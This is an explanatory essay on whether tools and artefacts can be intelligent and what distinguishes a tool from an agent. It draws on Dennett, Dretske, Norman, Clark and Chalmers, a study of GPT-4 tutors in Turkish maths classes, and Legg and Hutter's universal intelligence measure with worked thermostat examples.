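# Can tools be intelligent, and what separates a tool from an agent?

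## What "tool", "intelligence" and "agent" mean here

An artefact is an object someone made on purpose, usually to serve some function. Some artefacts do work that would otherwise take skill or thought. A calculator divides long numbers, a thermostat keeps a room warm, and computer programs now play the board game Go better than any human. Philosophers have long asked whether such things are intelligent and whether any of them acts in its own right. Since the 1940s these have also been practical questions in computer science, and part of the disagreement about them is over what the words mean.

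### Artefacts and tools

The standard philosophical definition of an artefact, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry, has three conditions. Someone must produce the object intentionally, which excludes the shavings left over from woodcarving. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick that a dog owner picks up and throws. The maker must also have a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when somebody tears up a sheet of paper for no particular reason. The boundary is unclear for some objects, such as a footpath that forms only because people keep walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden. It is hard to see why an identical path that somebody wore down deliberately should be a different kind of thing. Scissors and calculators are clearly artefacts, so this uncertainty matters little when discussing them.

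A tool is something a user employs to bring about an end, so whether a thing is a tool depends on how it is used, whatever its material. In *Just a metatool?*, Jon Dron gives the example of a pebble, which is a tool when someone rubs it along a knife to sharpen it, but not when the same pebble is part of a block of concrete. A pen is a tool for writing and the paper under it is not, but the paper becomes a tool when someone scoops dirt with it. A tool therefore need not be an artefact, since nobody made the pebble, and an artefact such as the paper is not always a tool.

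Other writers define these terms differently. The philosopher Randall Dipert calls an unmodified object in use an "instrument" and reserves "tool" for an object that someone has altered for the job, so he would not call the knife-sharpening pebble a tool. Dron's full definition is also stricter than the bare role. He requires an object with a purpose that extends the capabilities of an intelligent actor, who performs organised actions with it that change something other than the tool itself. The requirement for organised actions matters most. Dron counts a dish sponge as a tool but calls a dishwasher an appliance, because the machine does all the washing once someone has loaded it. A vacuum cleaner is a mixed case, because its motor works by itself but a person steers the hose.

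In the looser everyday usage, a dishwasher is still a tool because people use it to get clean dishes. This usage is better for comparing scissors with computer programs because it does not exclude, by definition, anything that works unattended. Dron's contrast then becomes a matter of how much of the work the user still organises.

### Three questions about a tool

Someone who asks whether a tool is intelligent may be asking how well it serves somebody's goals, how much of that success comes from computation, or whether it acts on its own account rather than merely being used by people. Scissors cut paper far better than fingers do but compute nothing, so the first two questions can have different answers. The second and third can too, since everything a calculator achieves comes from computation, yet few people would say it acts on its own account.

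Well-known definitions of intelligence tend to blend these questions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who condensed more than 70 earlier definitions into one, wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes both. Both definitions assume an agent, or at least something with wants. Read strictly, they exclude anything that is not an agent, however well it performs. That may be right, but it needs an argument, and defining the terms separately keeps the question open.

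Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to goals that are taken as given. Müller and Cannon contrast it with general intelligence, which also includes the ability to reframe a problem and reflect on the goals.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the contrast with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They drew the distinction to criticize a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival. Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument holds despite the distinction. The terms are useful whoever is right, and researchers have had formal measures of instrumental intelligence since 2007.

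Computational intelligence is the part of an ability to achieve goals that is due to computation rather than strength, shape or luck. The idea comes from John McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), which defines intelligence in general as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence in varying kinds and degrees. He rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a given machine is intelligent. He saw intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers had learned to program. He thought a program that performs impressively using only well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent".

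Agency is the capacity to act. On demanding accounts, acting requires intentions, while on minimal accounts it is enough for the system itself to regulate its surroundings to achieve a goal.

The demanding account comes mainly from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry treats it as the standard one. On this account, an event is someone's action only if it is intentional under some description. If a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting him is still something she did, because she meant to turn on the light. On the usual version of the account, a movement is intentional if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way.

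That seems too much to ask of very simple organisms. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an account on which even a bacterium is an agent. On their account, an agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. The account also requires metabolic self-maintenance, roughly that the system keeps itself alive. Its proponents concluded that artificial systems do not meet this standard, which excludes even the best Go program.

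On these definitions, a single object could be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" describes the part a thing plays in somebody's plans and "agent" describes a capacity of the thing itself. A sheepdog is a plausible example, since the shepherd uses it to gather sheep and the dog plainly acts. Dron is reluctant to call the dog a tool and reserves the word for the commands, treats and training methods, because his stricter definition requires the user to organise the work.

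### The intentional stance

One influential approach to the third question begins with how people predict behaviour. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thermostat will do from its materials and the laws of physics. As the room cools, a metal strip bends until it closes a circuit. Someone taking the design stance ignores the strip and assumes that the device works as its makers intended, so the boiler will come on when the room falls below the set temperature. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thermostat as a rational agent that believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, and predicts that it will turn on the boiler because such an agent ought to. All three stances give the same prediction here, though the third sounds far-fetched. Against a good chess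 computer, Dennett's own example, the intentional stance may be the only one that works, because an opponent cannot trace the circuits or the program but can ask what the best move would be. Dennett regarded the choice between stances as pragmatic. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

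So far, the intentional stance is only a method of prediction. Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) made the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. An obvious objection is that this would make everything a believer. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Dennett replied that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew it would stay put.

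The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs than the lectern, but Dennett thought it was about the most minimal case anyone could find interesting. Its half-dozen "beliefs" are not specifically about heat, since the same mechanism, connected to other sensors and switches, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagined engineers giving it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, some geography from which it can infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of choosing and buying the fuel. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do unchanged, until its internal states can hardly be about anything except the warmth of that room. On this view, the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of richness, though a very large one.

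Most defenders of the standard theory of agency do not accept this. They are realists about mental states, so they think agency depends on whether a system has the right internal states with the right contents, however well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behavior. This matters for machines because, if predictive success is enough, there is no obvious reason not to call some artificial systems intentional agents. Otherwise, someone has to examine a system's internal states and know what to look for.

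### Five test cases

Scissors work about as well as anything people make, yet they do no computation and nobody thinks they act. Somebody had to work out that two pivoted blades cut cloth cleanly, and everyone who uses scissors now benefits without having to work it out again. Dron notices the same thing about pens. A fountain pen contributes more to the writing than a quill does, so the writer has to do less. It is not clear whether any of the thought that went into designing scissors is now in the scissors themselves.

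A pocket calculator does everything by computation and beats almost everyone at long division. In a person, that speed would look like a sign of intelligence. McCarthy made a similar observation about digit span, which is how many digits a child can repeat back. Digit span correlates well with other intellectual abilities in children, perhaps because it measures how much information a child can handle at once, but the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. So a performance that is good evidence of intelligence in a child can be no evidence of it in a machine. It remains to explain what the calculator lacks, since it clearly can compute.

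A thermostat computes very little, since it only compares one temperature with another. But it keeps registering and correcting the temperature without anyone operating it, which makes it look more like an agent than a calculator does, even though the calculator is a much better computer. Whether the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm depends on what it means to have a goal. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, the computer scientist Sutton said in 2016 that a system has a goal when that is a useful way for an observer to understand its behaviour. McCarthy (1979) had already gone some way towards this view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, arguing that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, provided one does it conservatively.

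The philosopher Jonathan Bennett set a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which is that saying something "wants" a goal must identify a pattern that a single mechanical explanation does not capture. An animal's search for food meets this condition because the animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. A simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so saying that it wants something adds very little.

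**A Go program** is the clearest case of great ability at a narrow task. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. As late as 2007, McCarthy called Go programs very bad players. He thought they lacked the human method of dividing a position into parts, analysing each part and then working out how the parts interact. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors have since surpassed human players, and Müller and Cannon describe them as already superintelligent at their games. They also point out that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, including what the pieces look like. An adult playing against a small child may let the child win so that they both enjoy the game, but the program cannot take such a reason into account. It selects moves very well, but its makers gave it the goal of winning, and people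 disagree about whether selecting moves for a goal of that kind counts as acting.

**A language model run in a loop with software tools** is the newest of the five and the hardest to place. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. In the loop, the model writes an instruction, such as a web search or code to run. Other software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that some artificial systems are now generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Someone could accept this claim about intelligence and still deny that the systems act.

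Dron denies that generative AI systems are tools, at least in their familiar forms, because they do the work themselves and use their own tools to do it, such as programming languages and web crawlers. He also denies that they are independent agents, since they act on their users' intentions and have none of their own. He proposes "metatool" for a thing that uses tools to do our bidding. The looser definition allows for a tool that uses tools, because somebody still employs the whole system for an end. The loop is harder to fit in. After a person types one request, the system may take hundreds of steps that nobody asked for individually, each depending on the result of the last, and it is hard to say whose intention, if anyone's, the later steps carry out. The system corrects its course unattended, as the thermostat does, and selects among options, as the Go program does, but with a far wider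 range of means than either.

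## Whether a tool's intelligence belongs to the tool, its maker or its user

In *Mind in Science* (1981), the British psychologist Richard Gregory distinguished potential intelligence, the solved problems stored in tools, words and knowledge, from kinetic intelligence, the work of solving a problem when it comes up. The inventor of scissors passes potential intelligence to the people who use them. A tailor cutting out a sleeve needs some kinetic intelligence to decide where to cut, but someone else has already solved the problem of how to get a clean edge.

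Dennett adopted the distinction in *Kinds of Minds*. He agreed with Gregory that scissors both result from intelligence and confer it, because having a pair lets a person get to a good move more quickly and safely. He connected this with an insight he credited to Darwin, that copying a design takes much less work than creating it. Few people could reinvent the wheel, for example, but nobody has to because the existing design can be copied.

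Dennett put tool users at the top of a ladder of creatures. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try something and learn from what happens. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can first try out moves in their heads. Gregorian creatures also take in tools from their culture, which improve both the moves they think of and how they test them. Words are among the most important of these tools, so potential intelligence includes proverbs and multiplication tables as well as scissors.

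### What a tool stores

Dennett claims that making a tool embeds information in it, and that a better-designed tool contains more. In scissors, the position of the pivot and the angle of the blades are solutions to problems such as how to stop the cloth from slipping. The user does not need to know the solutions, or even the problems. The scissors therefore store solutions without the reasoning that led to them, and solve nothing on their own. The same shape would work just as well if generations of smiths had reached it by trial and error.

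A stored solution also fits only the problem that somebody solved. Ordinary right-handed scissors cut badly in the left hand because the grip pushes the blades apart instead of together. The scissors cannot work out what to change, as a person who noticed the problem could, which is a good reason to say that they contain potential intelligence but no kinetic intelligence.

Dennett also said that the more information is built into a tool, the more potential intelligence it confers on its user. His own example of chimpanzees counts against this. Some wild chimpanzees use crudely prepared sticks to fish termites out of their nests, but other groups have never discovered the technique and leave the termites uneaten. The stick contains very little information, and most of what matters is in the technique, which a chimpanzee has to discover or learn from others. Conversely, a clockwork singing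 bird contains far more design than a pair of scissors but hardly helps its owner do anything.

Gregory took his terms from mechanics, where a raised weight has potential energy that turns into kinetic energy as it falls. Lifting a 10-kilogram weight by 2 metres stores about 196 joules (mass times gravitational acceleration times height), and the weight releases the same amount as it falls, whoever drops it. Potential intelligence, by contrast, is not used up when it is put to work. Cutting cloth blunts a pair of scissors but leaves the solution in their design intact, and a manufacturer can copy that solution into a million more pairs without taking anything from the original. Potential intelligence also has no unit of measurement, and the effort put into a tool does not determine how much it provides, since a lucky accident can produce an excellent tool and years of work can produce a useless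 one.

The comparison does hold in one respect. Strictly speaking, the energy belongs to the weight and the Earth together, because a weight far from any planet has nothing to fall towards. Similarly, scissors are useful only to someone with suitable hands and something to cut.

### Norman's two views

This dependence on the user is central to the work of Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist who wrote about cognitive artefacts, which hold, display or process information for people. In *The Power of Representation*, he pointed out that a book is a cognitive tool only for people who can read, and that even then it will not help them reflect unless they know how to reason about what it says.

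In an earlier chapter, *Cognitive Artifacts* (1991), Norman described two views of such a tool. On the system view, an observer looks at the person and the artefact together. A pilot with a checklist remembers more steps than a pilot without one, so the checklist appears to amplify memory. On the personal view, the observer looks at what the pilot herself has to do. Her memory is no better than before, but her task is different. She now has to remember to consult the list, then read and interpret each item. Somebody also had to write the list, perhaps months earlier and with plenty of time to think. That earlier work is the potential intelligence, and the pilot needs her own abilities to draw on it.

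Norman used a game he called 15 to show how much an artefact can change a task. Two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose the first player has 8, 4 and 5 and the second has 2 and 3. Most people need a while to see that the second player must now take 6. The digits can be arranged in a square with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom, so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. On this square the game becomes noughts and crosses, and anyone can see that the first player holds a corner and the centre of one diagonal, so the second must block at 6.

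The square makes the game much easier for people because they can see a line at a glance. Norman noted that the arithmetic version would be easier for a computer program, which would have to calculate whether three marks form a straight line. The same drawing can greatly help one player and hinder another, so it makes little sense to ask how much potential intelligence the drawing has by itself.

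Another of his examples came from medicine. The psychologist Ruth Day studied a prescription for an 81-year-old man who had just had a mild stroke. It listed six drugs, each with its own schedule, and he had trouble remembering which pills to take and which he had already taken. The list suited a doctor, who thinks drug by drug. Day redrew it as a grid with the drugs down the side and the times of day across the top, and people answered questions about the doses more accurately, even though their memories were no better and the grid added no medical information.

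### What happens when the tool goes away

If an artefact changes the task but not the person using it, she should lose its benefit when it is taken away. She could also be left worse off if she has been using it in place of practice. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI tutors in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey.

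The experiment ran in the autumn of 2023 and involved nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes, aged roughly 14 to 17. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on exercises, and then they took an exam without help on very similar problems. Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others also had a laptop with one of two versions of a chat program built on GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" used the same model, but its hidden instructions included the correct solutions, the mistakes pupils commonly make, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

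The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports results on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, each program's score is the average score of the classes without AI plus the program's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the comparison group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, but their exam results were not detectably different from those of pupils who had never used AI. Yet the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

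When Bastani and colleagues gave GPT Base the most common message from pupils, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes do not seem to have carried over to the exam. Where GPT Base tended to make errors of logic on a practice problem, pupils lost marks on that problem but did no worse than usual for their group on the matching exam question. This fits the explanation that Bastani and colleagues favoured, that pupils used the program as a crutch and did not engage with the material. If so, a program that was always right would not fix this, and might make copying more tempting.

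The practice scores measure what Norman's system view describes, and the exam scores are closer to his personal view. Even the largest practice gain had disappeared by the exam, so the practice scores are a poor measure of the pupils' own mathematical ability. The comparison group also lost a tool, since nobody could take notes or a textbook into the exam. They managed without it, presumably because pupils with a textbook still have to work through most of each problem themselves. The loss also depends on the tool's design, because the same model did no measurable harm when instructed to withhold the answer.

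### Dretske on adding machines

If pupils copied a tutor's work, it would be natural to say that the tutor did the mathematics. A calculator is a simpler case. It can add 4,817 and 3,629 even if nobody has added them before, so its answer is not a stored solution in the way that a blade's shape is. When someone presses the keys and 8,446 appears, the calculator seems to have done the sum.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske denied this in *Machines and the Mental*, a lecture he published in 1985. He defended the same view in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), starting from a distinction between what agents do with instruments and what the instruments themselves do.

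1. Adding is an operation on numbers. Anything that adds by means of symbols must handle them as symbols for those numbers.
2. A system handles symbols in this way only if what they stand for matters to the system itself.
3. A calculator manipulates electrical impulses, and it was people who decided which impulses stand for which numbers.
4. What the impulses stand for makes no difference to the calculator, which would behave in exactly the same way if people had given them another meaning or none.
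5. The calculator therefore does not add. Its user adds, with the calculator as an instrument.

A standard fact about electronics illustrates the fourth step. Some circuits output a high voltage only when both of their inputs are high. If engineers let a high voltage stand for "true", such a circuit computes "and", but if they let a low voltage stand for "true", the same circuit computes "or", since its output is low whenever either input is low. There is a wider dispute about whether a physical system computes anything apart from such choices, and it affects how anyone can rate an artefact's computational intelligence.

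The argument has the odd consequence that scissors have a better claim to be doing their job than a calculator has. Cutting is a physical change that needs no interpreting, so scissors do cut, even though the tailor also cuts with them. On Dretske's account, adding does need interpreting, so only the calculator's user adds.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. A child can learn to add in columns by rote and get the right answers without thinking about what the digits stand for, and most people would still say that she is adding. Dretske could reply that the digits mean something to her on other occasions, such as when she counts sweets. But then he has to explain how anything comes to mean something to a system. Nerve cells also respond only to electrical and chemical events, and would behave the same way whatever an outsider took those events to stand for. Without an account of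 how meaning makes a difference inside a brain, the fourth step would show that people cannot add either. Dretske's later account of agency tries to provide one by appealing to learning.

### The vending machine in Panama

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, which a book about Paris has and the city itself lacks. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explained the common view that thoughts have original intentionality, meaning they have it in their own right, while books, maps and sentences have only derived intentionality, which they get from the people who make and use them. An encyclopedia is about things only because people wrote it for one another to use. If engineers put it into a computer that answered typed questions, on the common view it would still be just a tool, with no meaning except what its users supply. Dretske's third step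 applies this view to calculators.

Dennett rejected the distinction in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. His best-known example there is an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a physical state that Dennett called Q, which we can read as "this is a US quarter". A good enough metal slug also puts it into state Q, and we call that a mistake. But the device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-slugs, because its designers, owners and users want quarters, not because of anything inside it.

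Now someone ships the machine to Panama. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. In Panama the device goes into the same physical state as before, but the quarter-balboa is the right coin there and a US quarter counts as a slug, so the meaning of the state has changed although the device has not.

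Dennett also asked when the state's meaning changes. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he answered that it depends on whether somebody selected the machine for the new job. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it would accept quarter-balboas, it detects them correctly from the first coin. If the machine arrived by mistake, the first coin means nothing in particular, and the state acquires its new meaning once someone notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. On this account, a later user can change what an artefact's states are about by choosing it for a new job, whatever its maker intended.

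Dretske could agree so far, since the machine is only an artefact. The disagreement starts when Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose you want to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century, and you build a robot to house and protect you. You cannot foresee what it will meet, so you have to let it form its own plans, and in time it may pursue goals you never had in mind. Someone who believes in original intentionality has to say that all the robot's meanings still derive from yours. But Dennett, drawing on Richard Dawkins, argues that people are in the robot's position, because natural selection shaped us as survival machines for our genes. If being designed to serve something else's ends makes the robot's intentionality derived, then ours is derived too, and if ours is still real, an artefact's could be as well.

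An obvious reply is that natural selection is not a designer. A book about Paris gets its meaning from its author's thoughts, but evolution has no thoughts to pass on, so our states cannot borrow their meaning from it. Dennett accepted that selection has no mind and represents nothing. He therefore has to explain how it can be the source of meaning, and why that meaning should still be called "derived". He must also accept that there is sometimes no deeper fact about what a person means, just as there is none about the machine's first coin in Panama. He was content with this, and thought a shopping list kept in your head has exactly the same status as one on paper.

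Dretske and others who believe in original intentionality, such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle, have to explain where it comes from. If it comes from a brain's history of evolution or learning, they have to explain why a machine could not have a history of the relevant kind. If it comes from something else, they have to say what that is and how it affects what people do.

John McCarthy thought both sides were relying on misleading examples. In a letter to Dennett about the Panama paper, McCarthy (1986) compared interpreting a machine to breaking a code. A long message in cipher almost never has two solutions that both make sense, as Claude Shannon had shown with his theory of information in the 1940s. Artefacts with two good interpretations are rare for the same reason, and they arise only where the problem has some symmetry, as with two coins of identical size and weight. McCarthy expected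 a reasonably elaborate robot to have only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. If he was right, people cannot assign whatever meanings they like to such a robot's states, which weakens Dretske's third step. This does not refute Dretske's second step, because the one interpretation that makes sense to us might still mean nothing to the robot.

### The coupled system

Norman's system view suggests that the intelligence may instead belong to the person and the tool together. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) described a similar research programme, distributed cognition, which does not assume that all cognitive events happen inside one person's skin or skull. Remembering in an airliner's cockpit, for example, involves the pilots' own memories, the objects they handle and the information they pass to each other. Even a complete theory of individual memory could not fully explain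 how memory works in the cockpit as a whole.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that parts of the outside world can be parts of a person's mind. They compared two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Their principle was that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

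They did not claim this about everything a person uses. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also put the entries there because he had accepted them. A calculator borrowed for an afternoon would not qualify, and neither would the tutors in the Turkish school, which pupils had for only four sessions. A language model that somebody consults all day and trusts without question comes closer, although the person has not already accepted its answers.

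Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and in later work that the argument confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends in response to the air in the room and affects that air through the boiler, but nobody concludes that the bending extends into the room. Likewise, they argued, a notebook can affect thinking without being part of it. They also proposed that cognition must involve content that does not derive from anyone's conventions, which rules out ink marks because they have meaning only by convention.

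Their test assumes that original intentionality exists, so Dennett would reject it. Clark instead replied that some thinking uses conventional symbols even in the head. Someone who checks an argument by imagining overlapping circles is certainly thinking, though the circles stand for groups of things only by convention. Adams and Aizawa also argued, without relying on the test, that human memory follows regular patterns that notebooks do not, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list than of those in the middle. A science of memory that covered both would have few findings that applied to both. This is a good reason for psychologists to treat them separately, but less of a reason for someone who only wants to know whether Otto will get to the museum.

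The Turkish results fit both positions. Clark and Chalmers could compare taking away a tool that someone relies on with taking away Otto's notebook, while Adams and Aizawa would say that the exam measured the pupils' own minds. The experiment does show that a score means little unless we know whether the pupil earned it alone or with the tool. A school that bans the tutor from its exams grades the pupil alone, but an employer who will always provide the tool may reasonably want to know how well the person and the tool do together.

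### Holtgrave's robot-painter

When a person and a machine produce something together, it is unclear whether there are two agents or one. In *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), Holtgrave argued that with current AI there is usually only one, the human user, and that people see a second agent because they do not know how to use the machine properly. He did not deny that agency could be defined to include AI, but he asked why anyone would need to define it that way when they can already attribute the result to a human.

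Holtgrave imagined a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first only simple commands work, such as drawing a single line. When she asks for a whole picture, the robot fails badly or produces something unexpected. Over time she learns which instructions lead to which results, until using the robot is like using any other tool of her trade. A bystander will say that the robot made the picture, but the painter, who knows how to get what she wants from it, will say that she did. Holtgrave sided with the painter. He compared the bystander to someone who burns their hair by drying it with a toaster and then blames the toaster.

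He meant practical knowledge. A photographer can learn what a camera will do without studying the physics inside it, so it does not matter much that nobody fully understands the inner workings of a large language model. He gave a similar answer to the objection that AI systems respond differently to the same request. A person who throws dice intends a chance result, and no second agent decides how the dice land.

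Holtgrave is right that surprise is poor evidence of agency, since a broken toaster is unpredictable too. But his argument also requires that once a user has mastered a thing, there is no reason left to call it an agent. That seems false. An experienced shepherd knows what her dog will do in response to each whistle, and the dog still acts. Holtgrave considered a related case, a labourer on a building site, who is both an agent and, in a sense, a tool. He replied that the employer's lack of practical knowledge is not a plausible explanation when the building work fails, whereas the user's lack of it is a plausible explanation when an AI fails. That is a reason to treat the labourer and the machine differently when something goes wrong, but it leaves open whether a machine is an agent when its user has mastered it and it does exactly what she wanted.

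Holtgrave's argument is also about agency, and doesn't settle how much intelligence each party contributed. Two painters could be equally good at handling the robot although only one can paint without it. The Turkish pupils who typed "What is the answer?" knew how to get answers out of GPT Base. Holtgrave could say that they alone produced the solutions they handed in, but those solutions would still be poor evidence of their mathematical ability.

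## Instrumental intelligence, or rating an artefact by the goals it achieves

Most people rate a tool by how well it gets them what they want, without settling who deserves the credit. To turn such a rating into a number, somebody has to decide which goals count and how much each matters. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a way to do this for any machine, animal or person. They began with their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each part a mathematical form.

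### The formula

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The reward takes the place of an instruction, as treats do in dog training, because nobody can explain a goal to a dog, a fly or most machines.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased enough, a player who keeps track of the results will find a better plan.

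A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The formula gives every policy a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the policy.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that fixes how likely each observation and reward is after each action.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a general-purpose computer that somebody has to choose in advance, called the reference machine.
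- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will usually do well on their measure, because environments with simple patterns have most of the weight.

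*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that intelligence is linked to making good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is especially doubtful for tools. Someone who buys a thermostat wants it to work in houses, even if describing a house takes a long program, and doesn't care how it would perform in very simple imaginary worlds.

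### From thermostats to scissors

Legg and Hutter's formula requires only a policy, π, which they said could be anything, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard or an algorithm that prints the digits of a number. They also did not care whether the policy came from clever reasoning or a gigantic lookup table. So the formula drops the assumption in their informal definition that the thing being tested must be an agent in any richer sense.

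A thermostat therefore gets a score. Its policy is to turn the heater on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off otherwise. In a simulated room where comfort is rewarded, this policy earns a good deal of reward. The thermostat has no sensor for the reward, and the designer of the simulation decided that comfort should count. The score measures how well the thermostat serves that goal, whether or not it has any goals itself.

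Scissors can be scored only after someone decides what their inputs and outputs are. One person might treat the force on the handles as the input and the closing of the blades as the output. The scissors would then earn a high reward in an environment that simulates a skilled tailor, mostly because of the tailor. Another person might say that scissors have no outputs, so their policy is to do nothing. Even that policy scores slightly above zero, because some environments give a reward whatever the agent does. Nothing about the scissors determines which description is right, whereas a thermostat's sensor and switch make one choice much more natural than the others.

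Specialised programs do badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess carries little weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter pointed out that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They ranked it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A program that plays only Go would do no better than Deep Blue. Müller and Cannon call such programs superintelligent at their games, which is compatible with a low score because they are judging a single task and the measure rewards breadth.

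Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left later researchers to find a practical test that approximates it.

### What one bit can do

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments: an ordinary room, a room where an electrician has wired the heater backwards, and a room where the heater responds more or less at random. Real descriptions would need far more bits than the ones in this example.

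| Environment | Cost in bits | Weight | Thermostat's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Heater wired backwards | 5 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Random heater | 8 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner loses a little reward in the ordinary room because it spends time trying things out, but it discovers the faulty wiring and adapts. Its weighted total reward is therefore higher, at about 0.127 compared with about 0.118 for the thermostat.

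Now suppose that a different reference machine has a shorter command for ordinary rooms, so that the first environment takes 2 bits to specify and the others take as many as before. Its weight doubles to 0.25. The thermostat's score rises to about 0.230 and the learner's to about 0.227, so the thermostat now ranks above the learner, although neither device has changed.

The thermostat scores 0.1 higher in the ordinary room and 0.7 lower in the faulty one, so it has the higher weighted score whenever the ordinary room has more than seven times the weight of the faulty one. The ordinary room has four times the weight on the first machine and eight times on the second, so the thermostat comes out ahead only on the second.

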